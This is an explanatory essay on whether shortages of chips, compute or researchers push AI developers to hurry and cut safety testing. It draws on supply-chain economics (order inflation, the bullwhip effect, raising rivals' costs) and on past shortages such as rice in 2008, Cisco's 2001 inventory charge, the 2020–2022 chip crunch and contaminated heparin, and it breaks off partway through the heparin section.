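# Competitive pressure in AI development when compute or skilled staff become scarce

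## What AI developers can run short of, and why shortage might make them hurry

A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. They compete for customers and investors, and they all need computing power, skilled staff and data to build and run their models. Any of these resources can run short, as computing power did in 2026.

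A common worry is that a shortage of chips or skilled staff will make developers grab what they can, rush their models to market and spend less effort checking whether they are dangerous. But a shortage might instead slow the whole field and leave more time for care, because a company without chips cannot train its next model. Much of the disagreement is about who gets the scarce chips and staff, and what they give up to get them.

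### Training, running and testing a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. In *training*, a developer adjusts those numbers by having the model process huge amounts of text, images and other examples. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer a question or do other work. Both happen mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for computer graphics that AI researchers took up around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *Compute* usually refers to the combined capacity of the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular product has to answer enormous numbers of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute.

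*Capability research* is work that aims to make models more able, including the training runs themselves. *Safety practice* is what a developer does to find and reduce a model's dangers, such as studying why models misbehave, watching them in use, and holding back a release. It also includes *pre-release testing*, in which the developer's staff and sometimes outside specialists give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or advising on a biological weapon, and see how far it gets. Testing needs GPUs too, because the testers have to run the model. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts testing as part of safety research and concludes that a chip used for safety work neither serves customers nor helps build a stronger model.

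### Compute, people and data

Economists call compute a rival good, because while one company uses a chip no other company can. Nor can suppliers make much more of it quickly. Sastry and colleagues point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the inputs to AI, has estimated how long a developer waits for extra compute:

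| Way of adding compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The top row applies only while someone has GPUs to rent out. In a shortage, this fast route closes first, and developers that have reserved nothing must wait or take a slower one. There are exceptions, such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The biggest technology firms protect themselves by ordering chips years ahead from Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*.

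Researchers are harder to stockpile than chips. Few people know how to design and run a large training effort, and learning to do so takes years of study and practice. Hiring can make the later shortage worse. Sastry and colleagues note that many professors have left for industry, partly because industry has the compute, and that this may leave fewer people to teach the next generation. Researchers can also resign, which can hurt one developer within weeks and help a competitor by about as much, unlike a typical chip delay. A developer may not know how short of talent it is, because nobody has a good measure of a researcher's worth (citation counts are a poor one).

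Training doesn't use up data, so ten developers can train on the same book. But access to data can become scarce, as when a website's owner blocks automated collection or a publisher starts to charge. A developer that copied the data earlier normally still has it, so closing a source tends to hurt latecomers most.

### When a shortage is really a shortage

People use "shortage" for at least three situations, which give developers quite different reasons to hurry. In one, the price of GPUs rises until demand matches supply, and anyone who can pay still gets chips. The developer has a budget problem and will presumably drop whatever it values least.

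In a true shortage, buyers want more at the going price than sellers can deliver. Sellers then ration the goods by something other than price, such as place in the queue, contract length or their relationship with the buyer. Rationing rewards buyers who move early, whereas a high price alone does so only if buyers expect it to rise further. Rationing and high prices often occur together. Late in 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its prices by more than 20 percent and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

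A shock can also hit only one developer, such as when a data centre burns down, a court bars the use of a dataset, or a research team quits. Any pressure on that company to hurry comes from having fallen behind its rivals, who may have reason to relax. Export controls on chips fall between a shared shock and an individual one, since they affect every developer in one country but not those elsewhere.

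### The claim, link by link

The claim that shortage makes AI development less safe needs a chain of four links. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, can illustrate them.

1. *Shortage leads to rush buying.* Invented example: Alder will need 10,000 GPUs in the autumn. Its supplier warns of delays, so in spring Alder signs a three-year contract for 15,000.
2. *Managers divide the input differently inside the company.* Invented example: only half of the GPUs arrive on time, and Alder takes some from its safety team to keep paying customers served.
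3. *Safety practice gets less, or a release comes sooner.* Invented example: Alder's new model finishes training three weeks late. Alder keeps its launch date, and four planned weeks of testing shrink to one.
4. *Rivals respond in kind.* Invented example: Birch has all the chips it needs, but it does not want to launch long after Alder, so it cuts its own testing from four weeks to three.

A developer that rushes to buy compute and succeeds in hoarding it has plenty, and its safety team might get more. The risk, if there is any, is that the payments push the company to release early. At a panel hosted by The Information, Roman Chernin of the cloud company Nebius recalled start-ups signing three- and four-year deals in the GPU crunch of 2022, "not knowing if they would even still exist" by the end. Many such deals are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses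 the capacity. A company with fixed payments and no product needs revenue soon, which gives it a reason to release early. Even without rush buying, a company can divide compute badly among its teams because too few chips arrived.

How much a compute shortage reduces safety research depends on which uses of compute managers protect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a hypothetical developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. The split is his assumption and isn't based on measurements of any company. If this developer gets 5 percent less compute than it planned and cuts every use in proportion, safety research falls from 5 to 4.75 percent of the planned total. If it fully protects customers and capability research, safety research falls to zero. Moving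 compute between uses this way seems feasible, because Anthropic, as quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

A developer whose safety team is short of staff or compute can still test a model properly by postponing the release until the tests are done. Testing gets thinner only if the developer keeps the original launch date or postpones it by less than the shortage delays the tests. The usual reason a company won't wait is competition from a rival.

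The fourth link is therefore important, because without it one company would be careless but there would be no race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that when one company spends less on safety, the others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up spending less than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. The paper does not measure this effect.

### Shortage as a brake

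The opposing view is that scarce inputs slow every developer down. Epoch AI argues this about compute. By its estimate, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute lengthens the wait for more by about a year, and investors want to see returns from one round of building before they pay for a much larger one. At the recent growth rate of its compute, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay it until around 2035. Less compute means fewer and smaller experiments, and so slower progress. This argument concerns a gradual tightening, though, and a sudden shortage may have different effects.

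According to Epoch AI, developers could keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. A shortage would then slow frontier training only after developers had cut other uses of compute, possibly including safety research. Rich developers could also outbid others for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, and tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of it. A shortage could therefore stop a university laboratory or a start-up while barely affecting the leading developers.

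Semafor's opinion piece *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* argues that shortage has a different benefit, which is that it keeps companies from overspending and forces them to focus, as when OpenAI closed its video app Sora to free compute. According to the Hindustan Times, the freed compute was to go to coding and business products that would run on a new model. Shortage may produce this kind of focus, and the focus may make commercial sense, but it does not amount to extra caution.

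A compute shortage may also slow progress less than expected. In Gan's scenario, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research cuts the pace of progress to about 71 percent of its previous rate, because the pace varies with the square root of research compute. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but they can use that time only if they still have chips. Developers could easily release new models less often and also test each one less, in which case shortage would both slow development and make developers hurry, at least in part.

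### Telling shortage from ordinary rivalry

AI developers would compete even without a shortage, and competition alone may make them careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys mathematical race models, including some in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report some experimental support in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a simulated race in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and earned them more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so, even though nothing in the game was scarce. This result calls for some caution because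 it comes from exploratory analysis, done after the data had failed to support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full regression but not in another.

Competition doesn't always lower safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage developers to make their systems safer, and that anyone who blames competition has to show its effect in the setting at issue. Claims about the effects of shortage should meet the same standard.

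Much of the available testimony doesn't separate the effects of the pace of development from those of the soaring cost of compute. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers say they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. The article attributes this to both causes. Both are plausible, and outside testers can't tell how much each contributes.

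Two tests could distinguish them. The first is whether safety practice changes when a shortage begins and changes back when it eases. This can be checked against more than one GPU shortage, since the 2022 shortage eased before another began. The latest change in supply is harder to date because reports differ. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, but a few days later the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *周末鬼故事多一則？*, relayed a TechCrunch report that GPU price indices had stayed fairly stable.

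Another, more serious problem with relying on timing is that a boom in demand for AI both makes GPUs scarce and makes it more valuable to launch first. Testing could then shrink just as the shortage begins, even if rivalry is the only cause. And if testing doesn't recover after the shortage ends, the shortage could still have caused the cuts, because developers that have matched each other's cuts may be slow to reverse them.

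The other test compares the behaviour of developers that are short of an input with that of developers that are not, over the same period. A boom raises the stakes for both groups, so a difference between them is better evidence that the shortage itself matters. The comparison is still imperfect, because the developers most likely to be unconstrained are companies that own their data centres, such as Google, and these differ from companies that rent in size, age and how badly they need their next product to sell.

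The strongest evidence would come from combining the tests and measuring how much more the constrained developer changed than its rival. In the invented case, Alder lost three weeks of testing and Birch lost one. The comparison would attribute two of Alder's lost weeks to the shortage and the third to pressures on both companies. But Birch cut testing because Alder had, and Alder did so because of the shortage. When rivals respond in kind, this comparison will understate the harm.

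## Why buyers order more than they need when supply is short

Alder, the invented developer that needed 10,000 GPUs, signed a contract for 15,000. A buyer might order too many out of panic, but it might also do so after calculating that the supplier will cut every order, that the price is about to rise, or that a competitor would otherwise get the chips. Economists have studied all three of these motives, mostly in industries far from AI, and each makes sense only under particular conditions.

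### Order inflation

*Order inflation* means ordering more than one needs because the supplier will deliver only part of each order. Suppose three developers need 100 chips each, but only 200 chips exist and the supplier fills orders in proportion to their size. If each developer orders 100 chips, each gets 66.7. If one orders 150 instead, the supplier fills 57 percent of each order, so that developer gets 85.7 chips and the others get 57.1 each. Next time, all three order 150. Each gets 66.7 chips again, but the supplier now holds orders for 450 chips from customers who need 300.

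A developer has no reason to stop at 150 either. Under this rule, it gets its full 100 chips, half the supply, when its order equals the other two combined. If the others order 100 each, it should order 200, and if they order 200 each, it should order 400. All three developers can't match the other two's combined orders at once, so no set of orders satisfies everyone. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, find that proportional rationing may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. In that case, a buyer can justify an order of any size above its real need.

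Buyers limit how much they inflate their orders because the supplier might deliver everything they ask for. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) model this risk with one manufacturer and several identical retailers. The retailers place their orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. A missing unit costs a retailer p, and an unwanted unit costs it h. With unlimited supply, each retailer would order enough to have a p/(p + h) chance of meeting all its demand, which is 80 percent if a missing unit costs four times as much as an unwanted one. Lee and colleagues prove that when supply may fall short, retailers order at least as much as they would with unlimited supply, and usually more.

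Suppose two of the three developers order only what they need. The third thinks the supplier is equally likely to have 200 chips or enough to fill every order, and it loses $4,000 in business for each chip it needs but doesn't get.

| Order | Chips received if only 200 exist | Unwanted chips if supply is ample | Expected cost at $1,000 per unwanted chip | Expected cost at $2,000 per unwanted chip |
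|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 0 | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| 150 | 85.7 | 50 | $54,000 | $79,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The developer does best to order twice as many chips as it needs when each unwanted chip costs it $1,000, but only as many as it needs when each costs $2,000. If it can cancel for free, exaggerating its needs costs it nothing.

Buyers could cancel orders for free in many of the cases described in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), by the same three researchers. When computer makers expected a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s, they placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, but customers cancelled many of them after it lifted the limits. The unneeded stock and factory capacity cost the company millions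 of dollars. Motorola couldn't meet Christmas demand for mobile phones in 1992 and 1993, so distributors ordered far more than they needed in late 1994. Motorola reported record quarterly earnings, but its shares fell almost 10 percent once investors realised that the phones were sitting in dealers' stockrooms.

### The bullwhip effect

Inflated orders also mislead companies further up the supply chain. The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, and to vary more with each step away from the final customer. Procter & Gamble noticed it in nappies. Babies use them at a steady rate, yet distributors' orders varied far more than shop sales, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied still more.

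Forecasting alone can start the effect. A retailer whose sales jump will replace what it sold and order extra because it expects the higher demand to last. The longer the delivery time, the more future demand the extra order has to cover. In the model of Lee and colleagues, if half of each change in demand carries over into the next period, the variance of orders is 1.75 times that of sales when delivery is immediate. The ratio approaches three as delivery gets slower, which matters for an industry whose factories take years to build. The retailer may also guess that other retailers' sales have jumped, expect rationing, and order even more than its higher forecast calls for. Because rationing begins only when demand is high, this inflation raises the peaks in orders but not the troughs.

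Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour is a mistake. John Sterman studied the effect in 1989 using a game in which players run a supply chain for beer. He blamed the players, who tended to forget what they had already ordered and order it again. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens but show that perfectly rational buyers would produce the same effect. Training managers would fix the problem if Sterman's explanation were the whole story, but if Lee and colleagues are right, even AI developers with excellent purchasing departments will inflate their orders for as long as the rules reward it.

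The case histories show that buyers inflate their orders, but not how much this matters, and Hewlett-Packard's managers couldn't tell which of their orders were real. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (2019), a later statistical study, estimates that buyers' runs on inventory raised its measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent. That effect is meaningful, but much smaller than the anecdotes might suggest.

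Inflated orders make it hard for a chip supplier to decide how much to build. A supplier that takes 450 orders at face value will build too much, and one that discounts them too heavily will leave real customers short. Yet inflated orders may help buyers in the long run. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) shows that a supplier may choose to build more capacity under an allocation rule that buyers can manipulate than under one that leads them to order only what they need. Even then, its capacity will look far too small beside the orders it receives. A huge order backlog that an AI developer cites as proof of a severe shortage may therefore partly reflect its own industry's inflated orders.

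### Allocation rules that make honesty pay

Suppliers can ration in other ways. The table below uses the earlier case in which one developer orders 150 chips, the other two order 100, and 200 are available.

| Rule | What the supplier does | Developer that orders 150 | Each developer that orders 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Fills the same percentage of every order | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Linear | Cuts every order by the same number of chips | 100 | 50 |
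| Uniform | Offers equal shares, and passes on what smaller buyers don't want | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Past sales | Divides by earlier sales (equal here) | 66.7 | 66.7 |

In this example, linear rationing rewards exaggeration even more than proportional rationing does. Uniform rationing doesn't reward exaggeration at all, and Cachon and Lariviere find that it always has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone orders what they want. But if the three developers need 40, 100 and 160 chips, uniform rationing gives them 40, 80 and 80, so the largest gets half of what it needs however valuable its work is. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* proves that no rule can both make retailers order honestly and maximise their combined profit. Uniform rationing would also create a new way to cheat. If a chip designer set the same ceiling for OpenAI and a ten-person start-up, some buyers would set up several small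 companies to get more chips.

General Motors has long allocated scarce cars to dealers by past sales, and Lee and colleagues report that Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard were moving to the same method. A dealer then gains nothing by inflating an order, because its share depends on what it has already sold. But in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), Cachon and Lariviere find that retailers push up sales in slack periods to earn a larger allocation later, even when they don't compete for the same customers. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that rents GPUs it barely needs in a quiet year to keep its priority when supply is short. A new developer with no rental record would have the lowest priority.

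Suppliers could also end the exaggeration by raising the price until developers want only 200 chips in total. Publishing production plans is a milder option. Lee and colleagues think it helps when buyers are guarding against a shortage that doesn't exist, but it helps much less when the shortage is real.

### Prepayment and take-or-pay terms

Instead of changing its allocation rule, a supplier can discourage inflated orders by limiting how much buyers may later revise them. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in the computer industry under which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later the buyer may change the forecast by up to 30 percent, and four weeks after that by up to 15 percent. The order is then binding. A buyer who doubled the first forecast would have trouble reducing the order to what it needs.

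Take-or-pay terms go further by raising the cost of each unwanted chip. In the table of expected costs above, an increase from $1,000 to $2,000 was enough to make honest ordering the better choice. These terms deter less in a severe shortage. A developer that is certain the supplier will cut every order expects no unwanted chips, so promising to pay for whatever arrives costs it nothing extra. Developers may also be able to rent out spare capacity, most easily when everyone is short, which reduces the loss from ordering too much. A non-refundable deposit on the whole order would still deter a developer certain of cuts, and even a refundable one ties up cash, but deposits burden a start-up much more than a rich company.

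Buyers can also exaggerate how long they need chips rather than how many. When suppliers favour customers who commit for longest, as some GPU rental companies began to do in 2025, a developer may order only the 100 chips it needs but sign for three years when it can foresee its needs for only one.

### Buying before the price rises

Even without rationing, buying early makes sense when the price is expected to rise by more than the cost of holding the goods. A GPU that costs $30,000 today and will cost $36,000 in six months is worth buying now if financing, storing and insuring it costs, say, $1,500. But the buyer has to be fairly confident about the price. If there is a 40 percent chance that a newer model will instead lower the price by $6,000, the expected gain falls to $1,200, which is less than the holding cost, so waiting is better. Rented GPU time can't be stored, so buying it early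 means signing a longer contract at today's rate.

Lee and colleagues model a retailer whose supplier switches at random between a low and a high price. The retailer's best policy is to hold a large stock when the price is low and a small one when it is high. In their example, the retailer stocks up to 100 units in the low-price period and then orders nothing until fewer than 30 are left. The supplier sees a burst of orders and then none, even though customers buy at a steady rate.

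Buyers who fear a shortage can create one. Suppose three developers each need 100 chips this quarter and 100 more next quarter, and the supplier makes 300 a quarter, which is enough for everyone. A false rumour of a coming shortage then leads two developers to order both quarters' chips at once. Orders reach 500, and the supplier rations chips in proportion to orders. The two early buyers get 120 chips each, and the third developer, which rightly ignored the rumour, gets 60, or 40 fewer than it needs this quarter.

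A bank run works in much the same way. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can repay only some of its customers on any given day. If depositors expect others to leave their money in the bank, they can safely do the same, and no run occurs. If they expect others to rush to withdraw, each has reason to withdraw first, and this causes the run they expected.

The comparison to a bank run is imperfect because a bank pays the first people in the queue in full until it runs out of money, whereas a chip supplier can raise its price as the queue grows. A higher price discourages early buying unless buyers take the increase as a sign of further ones. A shortage can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the price moves slowly or buyers widely believe it will keep climbing. Suppliers must also be unable to produce more in time, and buyers must be able to store or reserve what they get. Chips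 and compute contracts meet these last two conditions rather well.

Such a shortage can also end by itself. In the example, the early buyers need only 80 chips each in the next quarter and the third developer needs 140, which adds up to the 300 the supplier makes. By the end of the second quarter, all three have everything they needed. The scare has delayed one developer and given the other two a temporary lead.

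### Buying to keep an input from rivals

A developer might also buy chips so that a competitor can't. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argue that making a competitor's production more expensive is often a better tactic than selling below cost to drive it out of business. The firm doesn't have to survive a period of losses, and it gains even if the competitor stays in the market. A competitor with higher costs produces less, which lets the firm charge more or sell more straight away.

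The tactic usually raises the attacker's own costs too. Salop and Scheffman show that it is still profitable if, at the attacker's existing output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), they construct an extreme case in which a company profits from buying an input it has no use for. In a simple numerical version, suppliers have exactly 20 chips. A group of small rivals needs one chip for each unit of service it sells, and its other costs rise by $1 with each further unit. A large company needs no chips and spends $10 on each unit. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units in total.

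If the large company buys none of the 20 chips, its rivals use them all, and it does best by selling 35 units at $45, for a profit of $1,225. Suppose it instead buys five of the chips and leaves them unused. The rivals can then sell only 15 units, so the large company sells 40 at the same price. The five extra sales earn $35 each above cost, or $175 in total. The purchase raises the price of a chip from $25 to $30, so the five chips cost $150, and the company's profit rises to $1,250.

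That is a gain of about 2 percent in a case designed to make the tactic work, and it would disappear if suppliers could make five more chips at the old price. More generally, Salop and Scheffman find that raising the price of an input is more likely to be profitable when customers have few alternatives and when rivals use more of the input per unit of output than the attacker does. It also helps if the attacker makes some of the input itself. A company that produces 60 percent of its own chips pays the higher price on only the other 40 percent, while a rival that buys all of its chips pays it on every chip. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that their models leave out any response by rivals, such as redesigning their products to need fewer chips.

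Real examples of companies overbuying to deprive competitors are hard to identify, since any large purchase leaves less for others. Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, considers it unusual for a company to buy an input just to throw it away. He cites an American antitrust case that included an allegation that the aluminium company Alcoa bought too much bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, to raise its price for competitors. He also describes a different plan, in which a large buyer outbids smaller ones until they close, then pays less for the input. The sawmill Ross-Simmons made a similar accusation against its much larger competitor Weyerhaeuser over the price of logs. Ross-Simmons won in the lower courts, but the US Supreme Court ruled for Weyerhaeuser in 2007 (Alderman and Blair, 2022, *Predation by the Dominant Buyer*). Salop, who argues for a demanding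 legal test in this second kind of case, disclosed that he had been consulting for Weyerhaeuser.

Under Salop and Scheffman's test, a company is overbuying if one more chip adds more to its total chip bill than the chip earns. The addition includes the higher price the company must then pay for all its other chips. They concede that this may be hard to measure. Even a warehouse of idle GPUs might not show overbuying, because the company could be waiting for a data centre to be finished.

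Of these motives, denying chips to rivals is probably the least likely to matter among AI developers for compute in general. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, which suggests that no single developer could easily corner it. The tactic is more plausible for something narrower, such as the next six months' output of the newest chip, because suppliers can't quickly increase it and rivals may have no good substitute.

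### Haste in buying and haste in releasing

The buyers in these models all hurry to place orders, but none of them chooses how long to test a product before selling it. The retailers in Lee and colleagues' model, for example, sell whatever arrives. The theories can therefore explain why Alder signed for 15,000 GPUs in the spring, but not why it cut testing from four weeks to one.

A rush to order chips leads to a rush to release models only if something else connects the two. Alder might hurry its release if it needs sales to cover take-or-pay bills, or if its supplier allocates chips by past use, because it would then want paying customers on its new model as early as possible. A self-fulfilling shortage could also leave Birch a quarter behind through no fault of its own, and tempt it to make up the time by testing less.

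Successful hoarding might even reduce the competitive pressure on the hoarder. If Alder has kept chips from Birch, Alder has less reason to fear being overtaken and can more easily delay its release for another month of tests, while Birch comes under more pressure. Whether Alder would use the month for testing depends on how much it gains by releasing first, which a theory of purchasing does not cover.

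## Rush buying and safety lapses in earlier supply shocks

Past shortages can help test whether hurried buying and careless selling go together. Buyers clearly rushed to buy rice in 2008, and to some extent did the same with network equipment in 2000 and computer chips from 2020. Contaminated heparin, cracking Liberty ships and leaky respirators endangered people during shortages. All six cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can show how shortages cause harm but not how often.

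### Rice, 2007–2008

The world price of rice tripled in six months. The benchmark Thai price rose from $335 a tonne in October 2007 to over $1,000 in April 2008, according to the rice trade specialists Dawe and Slayton. Yet *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008* (Childs and Kiawu, 2009), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that the 2007/08 harvest was the largest on record and that world stocks grew.

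The trouble began when exporting countries restricted rice sales. Vietnam stopped new commercial sales in late September 2007, and India soon set a minimum export price so high that it blocked most exports of ordinary rice. Both governments wanted to hold down food prices at home, and India had elections coming. Egypt and Cambodia later banned exports too. The countries with effective restrictions normally supplied 33 to 40 percent of the world's rice exports.

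Importers then tried to buy months of supplies at once. In mid-April 2008, the Philippines, the largest importer, sought about 500,000 tonnes of rice. It paid up to $1,220 a tonne, over $500 more than just over a month earlier, according to *Rice Crisis Forensics* (Slayton, 2009). In early May it asked for 675,000 tonnes, got an offer from only one supplier and gave up. The country was not about to run out, since it ended the season with about four months' supply in stock. Thai exporters, who faced no ban, made few sales because they expected the price to keep rising.

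The panic ended after the United States agreed in mid-May to let Japan re-export rice that World Trade Organization rules had obliged it to import. Japan didn't want the rice, and more than 1.5 million tonnes of it sat in warehouses. KBIA (2011), an American public radio station, reports that the announcement alone was enough to start the price falling. Nearly a year later, Japan had still not sold any of the rice to the Philippines.

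KBIA gives much of the credit to Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer, who had lobbied for the deal, but this may overstate their role. Within days of the announcement, Pakistan confirmed it had another million tonnes to sell. The Philippines also replaced its huge public tenders with quiet negotiations. By mid-December, the Thai price had fallen by more than 45 percent, even though India's ban was still in force. A weak dollar and expensive oil had also helped push prices up, so nobody can say exactly how much of the tripling came from panic.

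American shoppers also rushed to buy rice in the spring of 2008. *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (Hansman, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses scanner records from more than 10,000 US food stores. From 19 April to 10 May, the average store sold over 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 in other weeks, and in the busiest week sales were more than 65 percent above average. Shelf prices barely moved until the rush was over, and then settled about 35 percent higher. The warehouse chain Sam's Club limited customers to four bags each. Purchase records show that households were among those stocking up, although retail experts cited by Common Dreams (2008) saw little hoarding by the public and pointed to restaurants and small shops.

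A household might stock up because it expects a higher price, or as insurance because it doesn't know what the price will be. Hansman and colleagues separate the two motives using ordinary supermarket promotions, when shoppers know the price will soon go back up. If it will rise by 10 percent, they buy about 12 percent more. A 60 percent jump in a product's sales would therefore imply that shoppers expected its price to rise by 50 percent, if price were all they cared about. In the rice scare, each extra 10 percentage points of price rise implied by people's purchases corresponded to only 1 to 1.5 points of actual rise. Hansman and colleagues conclude that precaution mattered more than speculation, though measurement errors may lead them to underestimate speculation. An earlier abstract of *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* reached the opposite conclusion about the same episode, rejecting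 panic and precaution as motives. The reasons for the rush are therefore much less certain than its size.

The harm fell mainly on poor people in importing countries, many of whom spent at least half their income on food. Several countries had food riots, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job. Even in the United States, wealthier households stockpiled more and poorer ones less, probably because they couldn't afford to, according to Chicago Booth's *How Retailers Inadvertently Contribute to Hoarding*. People paid more for rice or went without it, but there is no sign that it became less safe to eat.

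### Network equipment, 2000–2001

Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, told investors in April 2001 that demand had exceeded its expectations throughout most of 2000. Parts were hard to get, so it stockpiled components with long delivery times and committed itself to buying more. Demand then collapsed, and in its 2001 annual report Cisco recorded a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, which it later reduced by $187 million. The net charge equalled about a tenth of the year's product sales.

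The company had little use for the surplus. By late July 2001 it had used up $572 million of the sum it had set aside. Only $49 million of this covered parts it managed to use after all, while $329 million went to settling purchase commitments, more than the parts it scrapped had cost it so far.

Business journalists later reported that some of Cisco's customers had placed the same order with several suppliers and cancelled the extras, as computer makers had done with memory chips in the 1980s. Cisco's own explanation does not depend on duplicate orders, because a company that remembers the last shortage and trusts its sales forecasts will overbuy even if nobody misleads it.

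Shareholders and staff were hurt most. Cisco lost about $1 billion that year and announced plans to cut about 6,000 regular jobs, although falling sales would probably have forced some of these cuts anyway. Its spending on research and development rose by 45 percent over the year, partly because it bought other companies, so it isn't obvious that the stockpile took money from engineering. The company recovered quickly, and by May 2002 it was reporting a gross margin of 63.1 percent, close to its level before the slump (Cisco, 2002).

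### Computer chips, 2020–2022

The chip shortage had real causes, as the pandemic raised demand for electronics while factory fires, winter storms and shutdowns cut supply. The US Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarises more than 150 responses from chip producers and buyers. It reports that median demand for the chips buyers singled out was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and that chip factories were already running at over 90 percent of capacity.

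Rush buying made the chip shortage worse. In March 2021, Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, blamed the shortage partly on "double booking" by customers who were unsure of their supplies, according to the Taipei Times (2021). He also warned of future overcapacity in less advanced chips. TSMC later found that it was shipping more chips than were reaching the public in phones, games consoles and other products. Liu concluded that people were "definitely accumulating chips who-knows-where in the supply chain", as Verdict reports.

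The Commerce Department's figures seem to contradict him. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, which doesn't look like hoarding. Both accounts could still be true. A minority of buyers could have held large stockpiles without raising the median, and distributors may have held the missing chips. The survey also covered the scarcest types, whereas TSMC was counting more broadly. And buyers who wanted government help had little reason to report a large stockpile. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the shortage came from double orders.

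TSMC responded by sending chips to the customers it judged really needed them, even if others complained. Suppliers can also ration this way, by ignoring orders and looking at what buyers do with the goods, but they need good data and enough power to withstand customers' complaints.

As sales of personal computers and phones fell in 2022, their manufacturers went from a shortage of chips to a surplus, while carmakers were still waiting for theirs. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion in August 2022, mostly for surplus stock, and the memory maker Micron wrote down $1.4 billion of inventory early the next year. The shortage had cost other people money too, such as car workers whose employers sent them home without pay when factories stopped.

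One report from this period does connect scarcity with safety. In February 2022, CNBC reported that Tesla had left out one of two electronic control units from the steering systems of tens of thousands of cars made in China. According to CNBC, Tesla did this to meet its sales targets during the chip shortage, and staff regarded the second unit as a backup. The cars could steer without it, and the report did not link any accident to the change. But Tesla kept to its schedule by leaving out a backup that customers wouldn't notice was missing, much as Alder kept its launch date by dropping three weeks of testing.

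### Contaminated heparin, 2007–2008

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers make it from pig intestines. China supplied much of the world's raw material. In 2006 and 2007, a viral disease spread through China's pig herds, which made the material scarcer and more expensive. Somebody in the supply chain began to add a cheap substitute, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. It passed the standard test because the test measured how well a sample slowed clotting, and the substitute slows clotting too.

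Patients began to have severe allergic reactions, some within minutes of a heparin injection. Blossom and colleagues (2008), in *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin*, counted 152 reactions in 113 American patients between November 2007 and January 2008. They knew which batch was used in 54 of these cases, and it was contaminated in 52. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions, but it could not establish how many the drug had caused.

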